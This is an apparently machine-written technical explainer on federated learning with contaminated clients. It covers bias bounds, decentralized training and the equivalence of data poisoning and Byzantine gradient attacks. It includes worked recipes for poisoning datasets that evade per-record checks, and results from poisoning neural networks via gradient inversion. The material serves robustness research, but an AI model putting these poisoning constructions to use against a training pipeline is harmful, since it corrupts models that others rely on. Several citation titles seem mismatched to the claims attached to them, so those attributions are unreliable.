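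| 3. Local strong convexity | Each client's expected loss has at least a fixed upward curvature at its minimiser, and its loss on its own records is convex throughout the set | Each client has one minimiser, and near it a small gradient means a small error | A hospital gives everyone the average dose, so x = 0 and the loss is flat |
| 4. Smoothness | Gradients and second derivatives have bounded eighth moments and change at a limited rate as θ moves | Gradients from n records stay close to their expected values | Recorded doses have such heavy tails that a few patients dominate every average |
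| 6. Non-vanishing bias | Each contaminated client's expected gradient at θ_0 has at least a fixed length | Contaminated clients remain distinguishable from clean ones | A measurement error becomes smaller and smaller as the federation grows |

If the clean clients were known, the assumption θ_m = θ_0 and Conditions 1 and 3 would be enough to identify the target. Conditions 2 and 4 allow the clients to estimate it from a finite number of records.

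The definition of θ_0 does not use Condition 6. A contaminated client's minimiser differs from θ_0 by definition, so Condition 3 implies that the client's expected gradient at θ_0 is not zero. Condition 6 only ensures that this gradient does not shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows.

Conditions 1 to 4 also restrict the contaminated clients, so the theory covers a narrower adversary than "any corrupted data". These clients' minimisers must lie inside the bounded set, and their gradients must have bounded moments. In linear regression the gradient contains x², so a bounded eighth moment of the gradient generally requires a finite sixteenth moment of x. Normally distributed features meet this requirement, as do any data whose recorded values are bounded.

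The convexity assumption excludes most neural networks. In their digit experiment, Wu and colleagues train LeNet5, a network with 44,426 parameters whose loss is not convex, so the experiment tests the method outside the theory. Softmax regression has a convex loss but fails Condition 3. Adding the same vector to every class's parameter block changes no prediction, so the minimiser is not unique until one block is fixed at zero.

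### Why contaminated clients must be a minority

Nobody supplies the list of clean clients, and without it the conditions do not determine whose minimiser is θ_0. Suppose five of the ten hospitals have their minimiser at 2 and the other five at −2. This could happen because the drug lowers blood pressure and the second five hospitals reversed the sign of y, or because it raises blood pressure and the first five did.

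All ten datasets have the same distributions in both worlds, so any method that uses only those datasets gives the same answer in both. The correct answers are 2 and −2, so the method must be wrong by at least 2 in one of them. Neither more patients nor a proof that every hospital trained correctly would help.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument precise for methods that succeed only with high probability. Suppose half the clients' models are at −1 and half at 1, and either half could be the clean one. If a method guaranteed an output within ½ of the clean clients' value with probability at least 2/3 in either case, that output would be within ½ of both −1 and 1 with probability at least 1/3. No number is that close to both, so no method can offer this guarantee when f ≥ M/2.

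With six hospitals at 2 and four at −2, the argument fails if at most four hospitals are contaminated, because −2 could be correct only if six were. When the clean clients share θ_0, limiting contamination to a minority also makes recovery possible. Suppose each hospital estimates θ from its own records, and we take the median of the ten estimates. Since more than half of the estimates come from clean hospitals, the median lies between the lowest and highest clean estimates. As n grows, all the clean estimates converge to 2, so the median does too.

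The two-worlds argument requires the contaminated hospitals to have the same minimiser. If four clean hospitals have their minimiser at 2 and six have unrelated faults that put theirs at −3, 0.4, 1.1, 3.7, 5 and 8, the cluster at 2 is good evidence that 2 is the right answer, even though the clean hospitals are outnumbered. An attacker who controls all six can give them the same minimiser, and so can a shared software bug. The limit of one half is therefore a worst case, but not an unrealistic one. Information from outside the federation, such as a small set of hand-checked records, can also identify the clean group.

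### Clean clients that really differ

So far all clean clients have had the same θ_0. If patients at different hospitals really respond differently to the drug, each clean hospital has its own correct θ_m, and a single shared model can at best estimate some kind of average of these values.

The parameter that the clean clients share can be defined by more than one kind of average. Boudou and colleagues use the parameter that minimises the clean clients' average expected loss, while Farhadkhani and colleagues use the average of the clean clients' own models. The two are the same if all the expected losses have the same curvature, but can otherwise be far apart. For example, suppose ten clients fit straight lines by least squares to y = x², with x uniform on (0, 1) for nine of them and on (1, 2) for the tenth. The average of their slopes is 1.2, but the line that minimises their average loss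 has a slope of about 1.62, because the tenth client's values of x are far from the rest and so have more influence on the slope.

With f contaminated clients, no method can guarantee to find the average exactly. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider guarantees of the form

error ≤ C × (largest distance between two clean clients' models),

up to a tolerance that can be as small as one likes once the clean clients provide enough data. They prove that C cannot be below f/(M − f).

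This is 0.25 when 2 of 10 clients are contaminated. The proof again compares two scenarios. Suppose the minimiser is 2 for eight hospitals and 3 for the other two.

- In the first world, the two hospitals at 3 are contaminated because their gauges exaggerate every change. The eight clean hospitals agree exactly, so the largest distance between them is zero and the guarantee requires the answer 2.
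- In the second world, the two hospitals at 3 are clean and their patients respond more strongly. Two of the eight at 2 hold invented data. The clean hospitals are six at 2 and two at 3, and their average is 2.25.

The datasets are the same in both worlds, so a method that returns 2 in the first also returns 2 in the second. Its error in the second world is 0.25, and the largest distance between clean models there is 1. The minimum value of C rises quickly with f, the number of contaminated clients. For ten clients, it is 0.11 when one is contaminated, 0.43 when three are and 0.67 when four are.

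These figures apply to guarantees that become exact when the clean clients agree. A method that always answered 2.125 would be wrong by only 0.125 in either world, but it would be wrong even in the first, where exact recovery is possible. Some error is unavoidable in any case, however many records each hospital collects. Contaminated clients can cause it without Byzantine powers, because the argument uses only datasets that a client could hold.

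Misspecification creates the same problem for clients with identical P(y|x). If the two hospitals had slope 3 only because their patients had larger values of x, as in the y = x² example, the slopes alone would not be enough to decide whether a defence should keep them.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to treating outliers as contaminated. Much of the earlier work on learning from several parties assumes that all honest participants would answer every question the same way. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this very unrealistic for applications such as content moderation, where genuine users disagree about which words are abusive. Removing the outliers can then mean ignoring a minority's views.

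The objection is strongest when no independent fact can settle the disagreement. A hospital with an unusual result can remeasure some patients with another gauge, but there is no equivalent test for whether a word is offensive. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that an attacker can always claim to have supplied honest data. A defence that accepts every such claim offers no protection, but rejecting them all would exclude honest minorities.

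In the second world, no single parameter fits every hospital. The value 2 is right for six clean hospitals and off by 1 for the other two, while the average, 2.25, is wrong for all eight. Farhadkhani and colleagues study personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model and a shared model helps clients with little data. They prove that, for linear and logistic regression, a client with enough honest records recovers its own model whatever data the others submit. The number of records it needs depends on what the others submit, so a small hospital with unusual patients has the least protection.

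## Calculating the bias from contaminated clients

When the clean clients share one θ_0, we can calculate how far contaminated clients will pull plain averaging away from it. This bias depends on the fraction of contaminated clients, the gradients they send at θ_0, and the curvature of the loss there.

### Where the average gradient reaches zero

Suppose each client has so many records that sampling noise is negligible. Training with the mean then stops at the value θ* where the clients' expected gradients average to zero.

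At θ_0, every clean client's expected gradient is zero. Contaminated client m has expected gradient b_m at θ_0, and b̄ is the average of these f vectors. The average expected gradient over all M clients is (f/M)b̄ = ϱb̄. Since this is not zero, training does not stop at θ_0.

Let Ω be the matrix of expected second derivatives of the loss at θ_0, averaged over all M clients. It gives the change in the average gradient for a small change in θ. To first order, therefore,

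0 ≈ ϱb̄ + Ω(θ* − θ_0), and so θ* − θ_0 ≈ −Ω⁻¹ϱb̄.

In the blood-pressure regression, the tenth hospital's expected gradient is θ + 2, which is 4 at θ_0 = 2. The average of x² is 1, so Ω = 1 and the shift is −0.1 × 4 = −0.4. This gives an estimate of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, which agrees with the value at which training settled.

Statisticians have used this calculation for decades. Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in 1968 to measure how an estimator responds to a vanishing fraction of outliers at one point (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, 2019). *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) derives it in the same way, by setting the gradient of the loss on the contaminated data to zero and letting the contaminated fraction go to zero. In that limit, only the curvature of the loss on the clean data matters. When one hospital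 in ten is contaminated, its own curvature can matter a great deal, so Ω here averages over all clients.

The formula is an approximation unless the gradient is linear in θ. For example, an intercept-only logistic regression might predict whether a patient recovers. If the true probability of recovery is 0.8, then θ_0 = log 4 ≈ 1.39. Contaminated hospitals record the opposite outcome, so each has an expected gradient of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at θ_0. The curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

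| ϱ | Shift by the formula | Exact shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0375 | −0.0371 |
| 0.1 | −0.375 | −0.340 |
| 0.3 | −1.125 | −0.897 |

The formula's result is about a tenth too large at 10% contamination, which is accurate enough for planning, but it is off by a quarter at 30%.

### The exact shift in linear regression

With squared error the gradient is linear in θ, so the expansion is exact for any ϱ. Let S_m be the average of xxᵀ on client m, which is the covariance matrix of the features if they average zero. The client's expected gradient is S_m(θ − θ_m), and so b_m = S_m(θ_0 − θ_m). If every client has the same matrix S, then Ω = S as well. Writing θ_c for the contaminated clients' minimiser, or for the average of their minimisers if these differ, we get

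θ* − θ_0 = −S⁻¹ϱS(θ_0 − θ_c) = ϱ(θ_c − θ_0).

The curvature cancels, so plain averaging returns the mixture (1 − ϱ)θ_0 + ϱθ_c, which weights the contaminated clients exactly in proportion to their number.

The main simulation of Wu and colleagues is a convenient first example. It has 100 clients with 100 records each, and 50 independent features with variance 1. Ten coefficients equal 1 and the other 40 equal 0, so ‖θ_0‖² = 10. Contamination reverses the sign of y, so a contaminated client's minimiser is −θ_0. If 20 clients are contaminated, the shift is 0.2 × (−2θ_0) = −0.4θ_0. Each of the ten non-zero coefficients falls from 1 to 0.6, and the squared bias is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6.

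The oracle estimator, which uses only the 8,000 clean records, is unbiased. With noise of variance 1, its total variance over the 50 coefficients is about 50/8,000, or 0.006. The squared bias of plain averaging is about 250 times that variance.

| Contaminated clients out of 100 | Squared bias of plain averaging | Variance of the oracle estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0051 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0053 |
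| 10 | 0.4 | 0.0056 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.0063 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 0.0071 |

The squared bias grows with the square of ϱ, while the variance that results from discarding the contaminated data hardly changes. The two are about equal with one contaminated client, but with five the squared bias is almost 20 times the variance.

The other corruptions in that simulation produce less bias at the same ϱ. When contaminated clients follow a parameter vector with five non-zero coefficients instead of ten, θ_c differs from θ_0 by 1 in five places, and 20 such clients produce a squared bias of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2.

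Replacing the features by 0.7x + v, with v uniform on (0, 1) and drawn separately for each record, also changes the covariance matrix, so the simple mixture no longer applies. The general formula gives a squared bias of about 1.06. Most of it falls on the 40 coefficients whose true value is 0, each of which ends up near −0.15, so an error in the features can make irrelevant variables look relevant. This happens because the corrupted features average 0.5 instead of 0, which makes the model's predictions at θ_0 too high by 5 on average. Since the model has no intercept, the fit can reduce this error only by lowering the coefficients.

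### Bias and variance together

In practice the estimator suffers from sampling noise as well. Let θ̂ be the whole-sample estimator, which minimises the average loss over all N records, contaminated ones included. Its mean squared error is the expected value of ‖θ̂ − θ_0‖². Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues splits this into a variance part V and a squared-bias part B:

E‖θ̂ − θ_0‖² = V + B,

V ≤ C L² / [(1 − ϱ)²λ²N] + O(1/N²),

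ϱ²‖b̄‖²/L² − C(ϱ/N + 1/N³) ≤ B ≤ C(ϱ²‖b̄‖² + ϱ/N + 1/N³).

Here L bounds how fast the gradients change with θ, λ is the smallest curvature of any client's expected loss at its own minimiser, and C stands for constants that do not depend on N. The bounds use ‖b̄‖², consistent with the discussion after the theorem and the derivation above.

Both bounds on B come from the shift −Ω⁻¹ϱb̄. If the loss curves steeply, a small shift cancels the contaminated gradient, so L appears in the lower bound. The shift is largest when the loss is flat, so the upper bound depends on the smallest possible curvature at θ_0. The clean clients guarantee at least (1 − ϱ)λ, but the contaminated ones may contribute none, since their losses need only be curved at their own minimisers. The same curvature bound gives the factor 1 − ϱ in the variance.

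A sharper result for V is that N × V approaches the trace of Ω⁻¹ΣΩ⁻¹ as N grows, where Σ is the covariance of the gradients. When the data are clean, the features are independent with variance 1, and the noise has variance 1, this trace equals the number of parameters, which gives the 50/8,000 used above.

The lower bound matters because an upper bound alone would not rule out plain averaging doing better than that bound suggests. But the lower bound can be very loose. In the blood-pressure regression with normally distributed doses, the theorem's moment condition requires L to be at least 6.1. The leading term of the lower bound is then about 0.004, while the true squared bias is 0.16. The theorem shows how fast the bias grows with ϱ, but the formula for the shift is the better way to calculate its size.

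The theorem has two further limits. First, it requires ϱ to be smaller than a fixed ε that depends on the curvature, the smoothness and the network, but it gives no value for ε, so it is hard to tell whether one contaminated hospital in ten is few enough. This does not matter in linear regression, where the direct calculation holds for every ϱ. Second, b̄ is an average, so it can be zero even when no b_m is. For example, if two contaminated hospitals have equally varied doses and minimisers at −2 and 6, their gradients cancel at θ_0, and the lower bound is zero or negative.

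### Why more records do not help

The number of records per client, n, affects the variance but not ϱ or b̄. Collecting records from a hundred times as many patients at every hospital would divide the standard error by ten but leave the estimate near 1.6, because the tenth hospital would also record a hundred times as many reversed outcomes.

This also happens with estimators other than the mean. *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) studies M-estimators, a broad class defined by a loss or a gradient equation, and in particular those that limit the influence of any single record. When a fixed fraction ε of the data comes from another distribution, such an estimator converges to its value under the mixture. For normal data in d dimensions with standard deviation σ, some contaminating distribution moves that value by at least σε√(d − 2)/12 when ε is small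 enough. Limiting each record's influence limits the bias, as the median does, but more data does not remove it.

The bias disappears only if ϱ tends to zero. Any rate of convergence is enough to make θ̂ consistent, but the bias may still be much larger than the standard error. If ϱ falls as N^(−1/4), then with 10,000 records ϱ is 0.1, so the bias is of order 0.1 and the standard error is of order 0.01. With 100 million records, the bias is of order 0.01 and the standard error is of order 0.0001. Both shrink, but the ratio of the bias to the standard error grows.

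For the bias to be negligible, ϱ² must shrink faster than 1/N, because the squared bias is of order ϱ² and the variance of order 1/N. In terms of clients and records, the ratio of the two is

ϱ²N = (f/M)² × Mn = f²n/M.

A single contaminated client is therefore negligible only if there are many more clients than records per client. In the simulation, which has 100 clients with 100 records each, one contaminated client makes this ratio exactly 1, and the table above shows a squared bias close to the variance. A million phones with 50 records each reach a ratio of 1 at about 140 contaminated phones, or 0.014% of the total. Ten hospitals with 10,000 records each would reach it at 0.03 contaminated hospitals, so a single one is far more than enough.

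If f²n/M stays constant as the data grow, bias and standard error shrink at the same rate and neither can be ignored. The robust statistics literature covers this borderline case. For example, *Higher Order Expansion for the MSE of M-estimators on shrinking neighborhoods* (2010) calculates the mean squared error more precisely. That work concerns scattered bad records, whereas contaminated clients contribute them in blocks of n. Once n exceeds M, the borderline case no longer arises, because either no client is contaminated or the bias is too large.

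If one of the ten hospitals with 10,000 records each is contaminated, the bias is one tenth of the difference between its parameter and θ_0, assuming doses vary equally at every hospital. With clean data, the standard error would be 1/√100,000, or about 0.003. If the sign of the contaminated hospital's parameter is reversed, the difference is −4 and the bias is −0.4, which is more than 120 standard errors.

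Much smaller faults can still make confidence intervals and tests unreliable. If the tenth hospital's gauge reads 1.6% high, its minimiser is 2.032 and the bias is 0.0032, which equals one standard error. A nominal 95% confidence interval then contains the true value about 83% of the time. If the gauge reads 5% high, the bias is 0.01 and the interval contains the true value about 11% of the time. An estimate of 2.01 instead of 2 is unlikely to change anyone's prescription, but a test of whether the effect exceeds 2 would very often give the wrong answer.

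### When one client outweighs the others

So far the tenth hospital has had a tenth of the influence, because the doses vary equally everywhere. In general, linear regression with one feature and equal record counts gives

θ* = Σ s_m θ_m / Σ s_m,

where s_m is the average of x² on client m. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) discusses the same property in economics, where a pooled regression coefficient is a weighted average of the effects in different groups, with more weight on groups in which the regressor varies more. With clean data this is sensible, since a hospital with widely varying doses has more to tell about their effect. Contaminated data can get the same privilege by accident.

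In the third example, the tenth hospital enters its doses in the wrong unit, so every recorded x is ten times too large. Its s_m is 100 instead of 1, which gives it 100/109 of the weight, or 92%. Since y still reflects the true dose, the hospital's own minimiser is 0.2. The pooled estimate is (9 × 2 + 100 × 0.2)/109, or about 0.35. This is much worse than the 1.6 that results from a reversed sign, although ϱ is 0.1 in both cases and the hospital's own minimiser is closer to 2 here (0.2 instead of −2).

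The opposite error causes little bias. If the recorded doses are ten times too small, the hospital's minimiser is 20, but its weight is only 0.01/9.01, or about 0.1%.

| Fault at the tenth hospital | Its own minimiser | Its weight in the pooled fit | Pooled estimate | Average of the ten minimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of y reversed | −2 | 10% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Doses ten times too large | 0.2 | 92% | 0.35 | 1.82 |
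| Doses ten times too small | 20 | 0.1% | 2.02 | 3.80 |

The last column is for a different procedure, in which each hospital fits the regression alone and the server averages the ten results. Dey, Basak and Das (2026), in *Linear Regression*, propose this for clustered data, such as firms grouped by industry. They were concerned with very large clusters. In their data for the Indian state of Tripura, one industry has 323 firms and the other 49 average 6 each, so about half of the records come from a single cluster. They prove that when coefficients vary between clusters, a few very large clusters can make pooled least squares inconsistent for the average coefficient, while the simple average of the clusters' estimates remains consistent.

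Equal weights prevent the tenth hospital from dominating the result by inflating its doses or its record count. But they also give full weight to a hospital whose doses barely vary and whose estimate may therefore be far from the true value, which is why the simple average does so badly in the last row. Dey and colleagues need an assumption that rules out clusters with nearly constant features.

Federated Averaging lies between the two procedures. With one local step per round, it finds the pooled estimate. If every client trained to completion before sending its parameters, it would return the average of the minimisers. The number of local steps therefore changes the bias, even with the same data and ϱ.

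An error in units may at least be noticeable during training. The inflated doses raise the average curvature from 1 to 10.9, so gradient descent diverges unless the learning rate is below 2/10.9, or about 0.18. The earlier rate of 0.5 would make θ diverge. An engineer might well respond by cutting the rate to 0.1, and training would then converge smoothly to 0.35.

### What training without a server inherits and adds

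Everything above concerns θ̂, which a server can find by averaging gradients. In a network without a server, each client ends up with its own parameters. Proposition 1 of Wu and colleagues bounds their distance from θ̂. Let θ_m(t) be client m's parameters after t rounds, δ_0 the largest initial distance from θ̂, and η the learning rate. If the starting values are close enough and η + SE(W) is small enough, then

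√( (1/M) Σ ‖θ_m(t) − θ̂‖² ) ≤ C { (1 − η(1 − ϱ)λ/8)^t δ_0 + (η + SE(W)) / ((1 − ϱ)λ) },

with probability at least 1 − O(M/n⁴). The first term fades as training goes on. The second stays, and depends on the learning rate and on SE(W), which measures how unbalanced the network is.

The proposition concerns convergence to θ̂, which is biased. Wu and colleagues combine it with Theorem 1 to bound the distance from θ_0. The main terms of the bound are of order η + SE(W), 1/√N and ϱ‖b̄‖. Tuning the network and the learning rate can shrink the first term but does not change the last.

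To define SE(W), let w_mk be the weight that client m puts on client k's parameters when it averages what it receives. The weights each client hands out add up to 1. The weights that a client receives from all the others need not, and SE²(W) is the average squared difference between those totals and 1. Wu, Huang and Wang (2022), in *Network Gradient Descent Algorithm for Decentralized Federated Learning*, compute it for three networks of clean clients:

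| Network | SE²(W) | With 10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, each client receiving from the next D | 0 | 0 |
| Each client receiving from D others chosen at random | 1/D − 1/(M − 1), on average | 0.39 for D = 2 |
| One client as hub, exchanging parameters with all the rest | (M − 2)²/(M − 1) | 7.1 |

In an unbalanced network, some clients' data count more than others'. Xin, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for decentralized optimization with first-order methods*, show that if the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the clients agree on the minimiser of a weighted average of their losses. The weights satisfy π_k = Σ_m π_m w_mk, so a client has a large weight if clients with large weights rely heavily on its parameters. In the hub network, the other nine clients take parameters only from the hub, so the hub has a weight of ½ and each of the others has a weight of 1/18.

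When all the clients are clean and share θ_0, these weights do not bias the estimate, because every weighted average of the losses still has its minimum at θ_0. They do waste data, because the hub's n records keep half the weight however many clients join, and Wu, Huang and Wang conclude that the hub network's estimator is inconsistent. With contaminated clients, the sum of their weights replaces ϱ. If the hospital with the reversed sign is the hub, the shared estimate is 2 − ½ × 4 = 0, and if it is one of the other nine, the estimate is about 1.78. One contaminated hospital out of ten can therefore bias the estimate more or less than it would with a server, depending on whether it is the hub.

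The learning rate also affects the bias. The clients' gradients average to zero at θ̂, but the individual gradients are generally nonzero, so a client that reaches θ̂ then steps away from it towards its own minimiser. Xin and colleagues find that a constant learning rate leaves an error proportional to η, and *On the Asymptotic Bias of the Diffusion-Based Distributed Pareto Optimization* (2015) likewise describes a bias that falls linearly with the largest learning rate in the network. The bound of Wu, Huang and Wang multiplies η + SE(W) by a measure of how much the clients' data differ, so neither term would matter if all the clients had identical data. A contaminated client makes the data differ more and so increases the error.

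For the ten hospitals in a circle, each receiving from the next two, training settles at the following values, ignoring sampling noise:

| Hospital | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.71 | 1.37 | 1.49 | −0.01 | 1.60 |
| η = 0.05 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.60 |

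The mean is 1.6 at either rate. At the higher rate, each hospital relies heavily on its own patients' data, so most of the error stays at the tenth hospital and at hospitals 8 and 9, which receive its estimates directly. At the lower rate, the hospitals' estimates nearly agree, and the error spreads evenly. A smaller η brings every client's estimate closer to θ̂, consistent with Proposition 1, but it moves the clean hospitals' estimates further from 2, raising their average squared error from 0.09 to 0.15.

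This does not justify high learning rates in general, because at η = 0.5 the sampling variance at each hospital is about three times that of the pooled estimate, and the extra variance would bring no benefit if all ten hospitals were clean. But it does mean that methods for improving agreement between clients can backfire. One such method, gradient tracking, has each client follow a running estimate of the network's average gradient instead of its own gradient. Xin and colleagues explain that this removes the error due to a constant learning rate and takes every client to the exact minimiser of the average loss. For these ten hospitals, that minimiser is 1.6.

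## Judging whether corrupted data can imitate arbitrary updates

The biases calculated so far came from particular faults, such as a reversed sign or a wrong unit. An attacker who chooses the records will look for records that cause larger biases. If the worst dataset does as much damage as the worst sequence of updates, knowing that a hostile client follows the protocol does not justify a weaker defence.

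### One vector at one point

Suppose a Byzantine client sends updates that converge to a vector g, and training with mean aggregation converges to θ_A. The updates sum to zero there, so the other clients' gradients sum to −g. If a contaminated client takes the Byzantine client's place with a dataset whose average gradient at θ_A is g, the updates still sum to zero at θ_A. When every loss is convex, θ_A then minimises the average loss, so training ends there too, provided the minimum is unique and the learning rate is small enough. Under these conditions, the contaminated client only needs g to lie in its reachable set at θ_A, and doesn't have to imitate the whole sequence of updates.

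In the blood-pressure regression with unlimited values, corrupted data can imitate any update. For example, the tenth hospital can bring the shared estimate to −10 by entering x = 1 and y = −118 for every patient.

Limits on the values change this. With the data-entry form that rejects doses beyond ±2 and pressure changes beyond ±10, the most damaging dataset has x = 2 and y = −10 in every record. Its minimiser is −5 and its average x² is 4, so the pooled estimate is (9 × 2 + 4 × (−5))/13, or about −0.15. No fixed dataset from one hospital can push the estimate lower, though a Byzantine hospital could still move it anywhere. Two contaminated hospitals could lower it to −1.5, so an attacker who wants −1 needs a second hospital. Lu, Kamath and Yu derive a threshold of this kind for popular machine-learning models. Poisoned data can produce certain target parameters only if they make up a large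 enough share of the training set.

The argument does not cover attacks whose updates never settle, or losses that are not convex.

### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a version of this result for personalised federated learning. Each client m keeps its own model, φ_m, and the server keeps a shared model, θ. Apart from a small penalty on the size of each φ_m, training minimises

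Σ_m [ Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i; φ_m) + λ‖θ − φ_m‖² ],

where the inner sum runs over client m's records and λ sets how strongly the penalty ties the client's model to the shared one. In each round the server sends θ, the client refits φ_m and returns the gradient of the penalty with respect to θ, which is 2λ(θ − φ_m). The server adds up these updates and moves θ the opposite way. The theorem also allows the penalty λ‖θ − φ_m‖, without the square, and a smoothed version of it.

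It makes the following assumptions:

- Every client's loss is convex, and the learning rate is constant.
- Whatever the other clients submit, the system recovers a client's preferred model, to within any tolerance and with any probability below 1, if the client supplies enough honest records. Linear and logistic regression have this property.
- One client attacks, and its updates converge to a limit. Each update must also be plausible, meaning that some φ could have produced it or come arbitrarily close, because the server can detect and ignore any other.

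For any θ_A and any fixed data held by the other clients, the attacker can make θ converge to θ_A by sending such updates if and only if, for every ε > 0, some choice of the attacker's dataset brings the trained θ within ε of θ_A.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's abstract, which describes reducing every gradient attack to data poisoning and does not mention convergence. The theorem does not cover an attacker who keeps changing direction to stop training from converging.

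The two attacks can also be equivalent because both fail. With the squared penalty, every vector is a plausible update, and a distant φ_m pulls hard on θ. Without the square, no plausible update is longer than λ. If nine hospitals have their own models at 2 and the tenth attacks, its pull of at most λ cannot overcome theirs. θ then stays at 2 whether the tenth hospital invents updates or patient data.

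### From updates to a model, and from a model to data

The first step of the proof replaces the attacker's updates with a single model, φ_A, that the attacker reports in every round. If the attacker's updates tend to g while θ tends to θ_A, the other clients' updates at θ_A sum to −g, so the attacker needs a φ_A that produces the update g at θ_A. With the squared penalty, 2λ(θ_A − φ_A) = g, which gives φ_A = θ_A − g/(2λ). All the updates then cancel at θ_A and, by convexity, training ends there.

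In the second step, the attacker replaces the model with a dataset, drawing features as an honest client would and generating outcomes from φ_A. The recovery assumption holds for any client whose records follow some model, honest or not. With enough such records, the attacker's fitted model therefore comes as close to φ_A as the attacker wants, and θ comes correspondingly close to θ_A. The property that protects a clean hospital with unusual patients thus also lets an attacker install a model of its choice.

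The converse is immediate, because every data attack is also an attack on updates.

For the ten hospitals, set λ = ½, so that each update is θ − φ_m, and suppose the nine clean hospitals have so many records that their own models stay at 2. If the attacker wants θ = 0, the clean hospitals send −2 each at that point, or −18 in total. To cancel this, the tenth hospital must send +18, which requires φ_A = −18. It can invent patients with y = −18x. Since y is the fall in blood pressure, a negative y means the pressure rose.

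### What the attack costs

The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists but does not limit its size or how strange its records may be. For linear regression with the squared penalty, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single record can reach any θ_A exactly. Its features grow in proportion to M, because they must offset the sum of the other clients' updates, and its outcome grows in proportion to M². In the hospital example, one patient with x = 18 and y = −325 brings θ to 0. With 100 hospitals, x would be 198 and y −39,205. Basic outlier detection could flag such a record.

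The attacker can avoid extreme values by using more records. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that about M² points with features of ordinary size also work. Each row of this table brings θ to 0 in the ten-hospital example:

| Invented patients | Dose of each, x | Fall in pressure of each, y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −325 |
| 18 | 1 | −19 |
| 324 | 0.056 | −2 |

If the hospital's software checks only the doses, about M records are enough. If it also checks the outcomes, about M² are needed. The data-entry form would reject the first two datasets but accept the third, in which no single patient looks odd. A sample of 324 patients with almost exactly the average dose is unlikely, but a check on one record at a time cannot detect that.

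More records help the attacker because the system adds up the losses on a client's records. Farhadkhani and colleagues chose a sum because, if each client's loss were an average, extra records would never give the client's own data more weight against the penalty, and a client with plenty of honest data could not recover its model. They compared the two methods on pictures of clothing, 60% of them randomly labelled. One client had 60,000 images and ten others had 10 each. Summing gave accuracies of about 80%, compared with 52% to 58% for averaging.

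But averaging would limit the attacker. If all ten hospitals averaged their losses and used the data-entry form, the tenth could not pull θ below about 0.80, no matter how many patients it invented.

### The digit experiment

Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the attack on linear classification of handwritten digits. Ten honest clients held 6,000 images each. One attacker wanted the shared model to label every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, which would reduce the model's accuracy to zero if it succeeded completely.

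They began with an attack on the updates, which estimates the other clients' total gradient from the last change in the shared model. It worked against the squared penalty but not the unsquared one. They then turned the successful attack into data. The attacker, one client in eleven, added 2,000 fabricated points to 60,000 honest ones, about 3% of the records, and the shared model adopted the attacker's labels.

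Several features of the experiment make the attack look cheaper than it would be in practice:

- Training started close to the poisoned solution that the theory predicts, because convergence was slow. The result therefore confirms that the poisoned model is the minimum, but doesn't show how long ordinary training would take to get there.
- Many fabricated images had pixel values outside the range of real ones, so a range check would have rejected them. A version with valid pixels needed about 100,000 points, and its attacker faced only two honest clients.
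- The fabricated points carried a probability for each digit instead of one label. A real attacker would have to submit each image many times with different labels to get the same effect.

The number of points also has to grow with the number of honest clients, because each honest client adds to the pull that the attacker's data must overcome.

### Why deep networks fall outside the theorem

Swapping two neurons in a network, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. Data can't determine which of the two arrangements is the preferred model, so the recovery assumption fails. The loss is not convex either.

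The theory does apply if the clients retrain only the last layer. The earlier layers then stay fixed and turn each image into a list of numbers, which the last layer classifies with an ordinary linear model. Farhadkhani and colleagues ran their attack successfully on the last layer of a network for small colour photographs, but their attacker submitted the lists of numbers directly. They acknowledge that this is not quite data poisoning, because a real attacker would need an image that the earlier layers turn into the right list. Finding one is not straightforward, although researchers have done something similar for some networks.

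### Neural networks with new data every round

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, studied experimentally what the theorem leaves open. For three known attacks on updates, they searched in each round for images whose gradients were as close as possible to the malicious ones. Privacy researchers use the same kind of search, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct private images from their gradients. A matching image is known to exist in that case, but may not exist for a malicious gradient.

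The main test used a convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%. Poisoned images made up between 1% and 48% of each training batch. Bouaziz and colleagues compared ordinary gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. They also tested Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages the updates closest to their neighbours.

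With ordinary steps and the mean, poisoned images were sometimes as destructive as arbitrary updates. Little Is Enough, one of the three attacks, shifts the average clean gradient by a multiple of its standard deviation. With 1% of the images poisoned, it made training diverge in three of four runs. The other two only slowed training slightly at that level, although all three had reduced the network to guessing when the updates were unrestricted.

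Under Adam the gap was much wider. The table shows the best validation accuracy during training, with the range over the three attacks:

| Poisoned share | Arbitrary updates | Images only | Epochs to the best result, images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 9.9–10.2% | 66.3–66.4% | 5–6 |
| 5% | 9.8–10.3% | 65.3–66.5% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.0–10.1% | 63.6–65.7% | 10–19 |
| 20% | 10.0–10.2% | 61.2–62.5% | 17–34 |

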